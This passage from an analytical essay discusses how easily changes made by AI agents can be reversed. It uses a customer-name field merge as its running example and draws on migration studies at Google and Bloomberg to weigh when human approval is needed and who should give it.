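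The six-step plan lets the agent ask less often. It can add full_name, write both forms and copy the old names without approval, because going back takes minutes. It should ask the API's owner before outside programs see the new field, and ask again before the old writes stop. The request should describe the consequence and not just the code, for example:

- From Monday, the company will no longer record family names separately.
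- Going back would take about 4 hours of settling names after a day and 125 after a month.
- Two programs outside the company still read the old field.

A person can judge this in a few minutes. *Specification-first convergence* similarly moves the checking to a specification written before the code. In the case it describes, an agent changed 189 files and nobody reviewed the code.

The agent may not get an answer, so it should also do its waiting while the company still writes both forms. Each day of waiting then adds about 20 minutes of upkeep, compared with more than four hours of extra work to go back if the agent has already stopped the old writes. It shouldn't treat silence as approval to stop the old writes.

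### Who decides when other people pay

In the earlier estimate, outside programs accounted for 45% of the daily growth in the reversal cost. The manager who asked for a tidier database bears none of that share and may approve the merge too easily. Someone who answers to the API's users, such as the API's owner, should approve it instead, after seeing the outside costs separately from the company's own.

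Requiring every client to agree would go too far the other way. If each of 40 firms has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all agree is only 13% (0.95⁴⁰), and a single firm could block a change that helps everyone else. Where the contract doesn't promise the old fields, a workable compromise is to let the company decide, but only after it gives clients notice and a chance to object. It could keep the old fields longer for firms that object, or pay for each firm's two days of work. Paying would make the company count those days when it weighs a change's benefit against its cost. If the contract does promise the fields, the company has to get the clients' agreement or wait until the contract ends.

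Google has a similar rule for its own code. The team that owns a file must accept changes to it. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes three developers who used AI to make 595 changes across the company. The changes went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams. AI had reduced the number of people needed to write the code, but the owners still had to approve it.

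### Whether AI labour makes going back cheap

AI has made some migrations much faster, which could make entrenched formats easier to replace. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts Google's machine-learning models from one programming framework, TensorFlow, to another, JAX. Experts had needed about 16 hours to convert one production model by hand and 32 hours for another. When AI wrote the code, review and repairs took about 2 and 5 hours. For small models, experts estimated that the work went only 1.7 times as fast. Many of the converted models were not yet in use, so errors that appear later could reduce the time saved.

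If the delivery firm and the others get the larger speed-up, each needs 2 hours instead of 16 to return to the old fields. The expected work of reversing the original one-evening merge then falls from 210 hours to about 127. Even if programming took no time, about 116 hours would remain, nearly all of them spent settling names.

A language model can also help with the names. It can handle Icelandic and Hungarian names better than a simple splitting rule, and it could write to customers whose names are ambiguous and process their replies. But only the customer can settle some names, and some customers will never answer.

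Data created after a change can also limit an agent's ability to undo it. Ziftci and colleagues studied code changes that widened Google's identification numbers from 32 to 64 bits because the company was running out of short ones. The developers estimated that AI halved the time this took. An agent could presumably change the code back just as quickly, but once Google has issued a number above 2,147,483,647, the old format can't store it.

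Agents can work very quickly when one team controls everything that has to change. Agent Swarm's *SQLite to PostgreSQL in 6 Days* (2026) is the log of a team that builds software for running groups of AI agents. On Friday 20 November, the team's production data was in a single 87-gigabyte SQLite file. The team was moving to PostgreSQL, which several processes can share, and had originally aimed to finish by Christmas. It told its agents to make every end-to-end test pass on both databases. It copied 24 million rows three times and held rehearsals before the final switch at 01:44 the following Thursday. The first error appeared two minutes later.

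The account comes from a company with a product to promote, but it shows a good way to keep a change reversible. Both database systems remain supported, and a setting selects between them, so switching the program back is easy. Moving the data back is harder, because the team would have to copy everything PostgreSQL had received since 01:44 unless it had also kept writing to the old file. This is still a fairly easy case, because both systems can store the same facts and few outside programs depend on which one is in use.

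Agents also create dependents faster. According to paddo, Vercel's chief executive said in June 2026 that agents triggered more than half of the company's six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. That figure includes previews, so it doesn't measure how much finished software agents produce. If agents also update client programs, firms that once took months to adopt full_name could adopt it on the first day.

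The table compares the hours needed to change outside programs back, using the earlier case of 40 clients and the same chances of discovery.

| How clients adapt | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 programs gradually, 16 hours each to change back | 24 | 512 | 640 | 294 |
| 40 programs at once, 2 hours each | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 150 programs at once, 2 hours each | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

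With agents on both sides, going back becomes harder on the first day but much easier after a month. The advantage after a month disappears if easier programming leads people to build nearly four times as many client programs.

The two-hour figure also applies only if every firm wants to make the change. Corchero and colleagues used AI to prepare 2,333 migrations for teams at Bloomberg. By the end of June 2026, at least two months after each proposal, the teams had adopted 729 and had made no decision on 1,375. Corchero and colleagues explain that making a change easier to produce does not make it easier to absorb, because the receiving team still has to review, test and deploy it. Teams adopted 34.2% of the changes to C++ projects, which the system could build and test in advance, but only 10.5% of the changes to Python packages, where many faults appear only when the program runs. Some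 rejected proposals still helped, since 34 of 51 Python projects that had turned one down later made the change themselves.

Suppose the company sent ready-made code to the 32 outside firms that had adopted full_name within a month. If they responded like Bloomberg's C++ teams, only about 11 would have switched back two months later. Firms whose deliveries had stopped would surely act sooner than teams with a low-priority update, but the company would have to keep supplying full_name to the others until they chose to switch.
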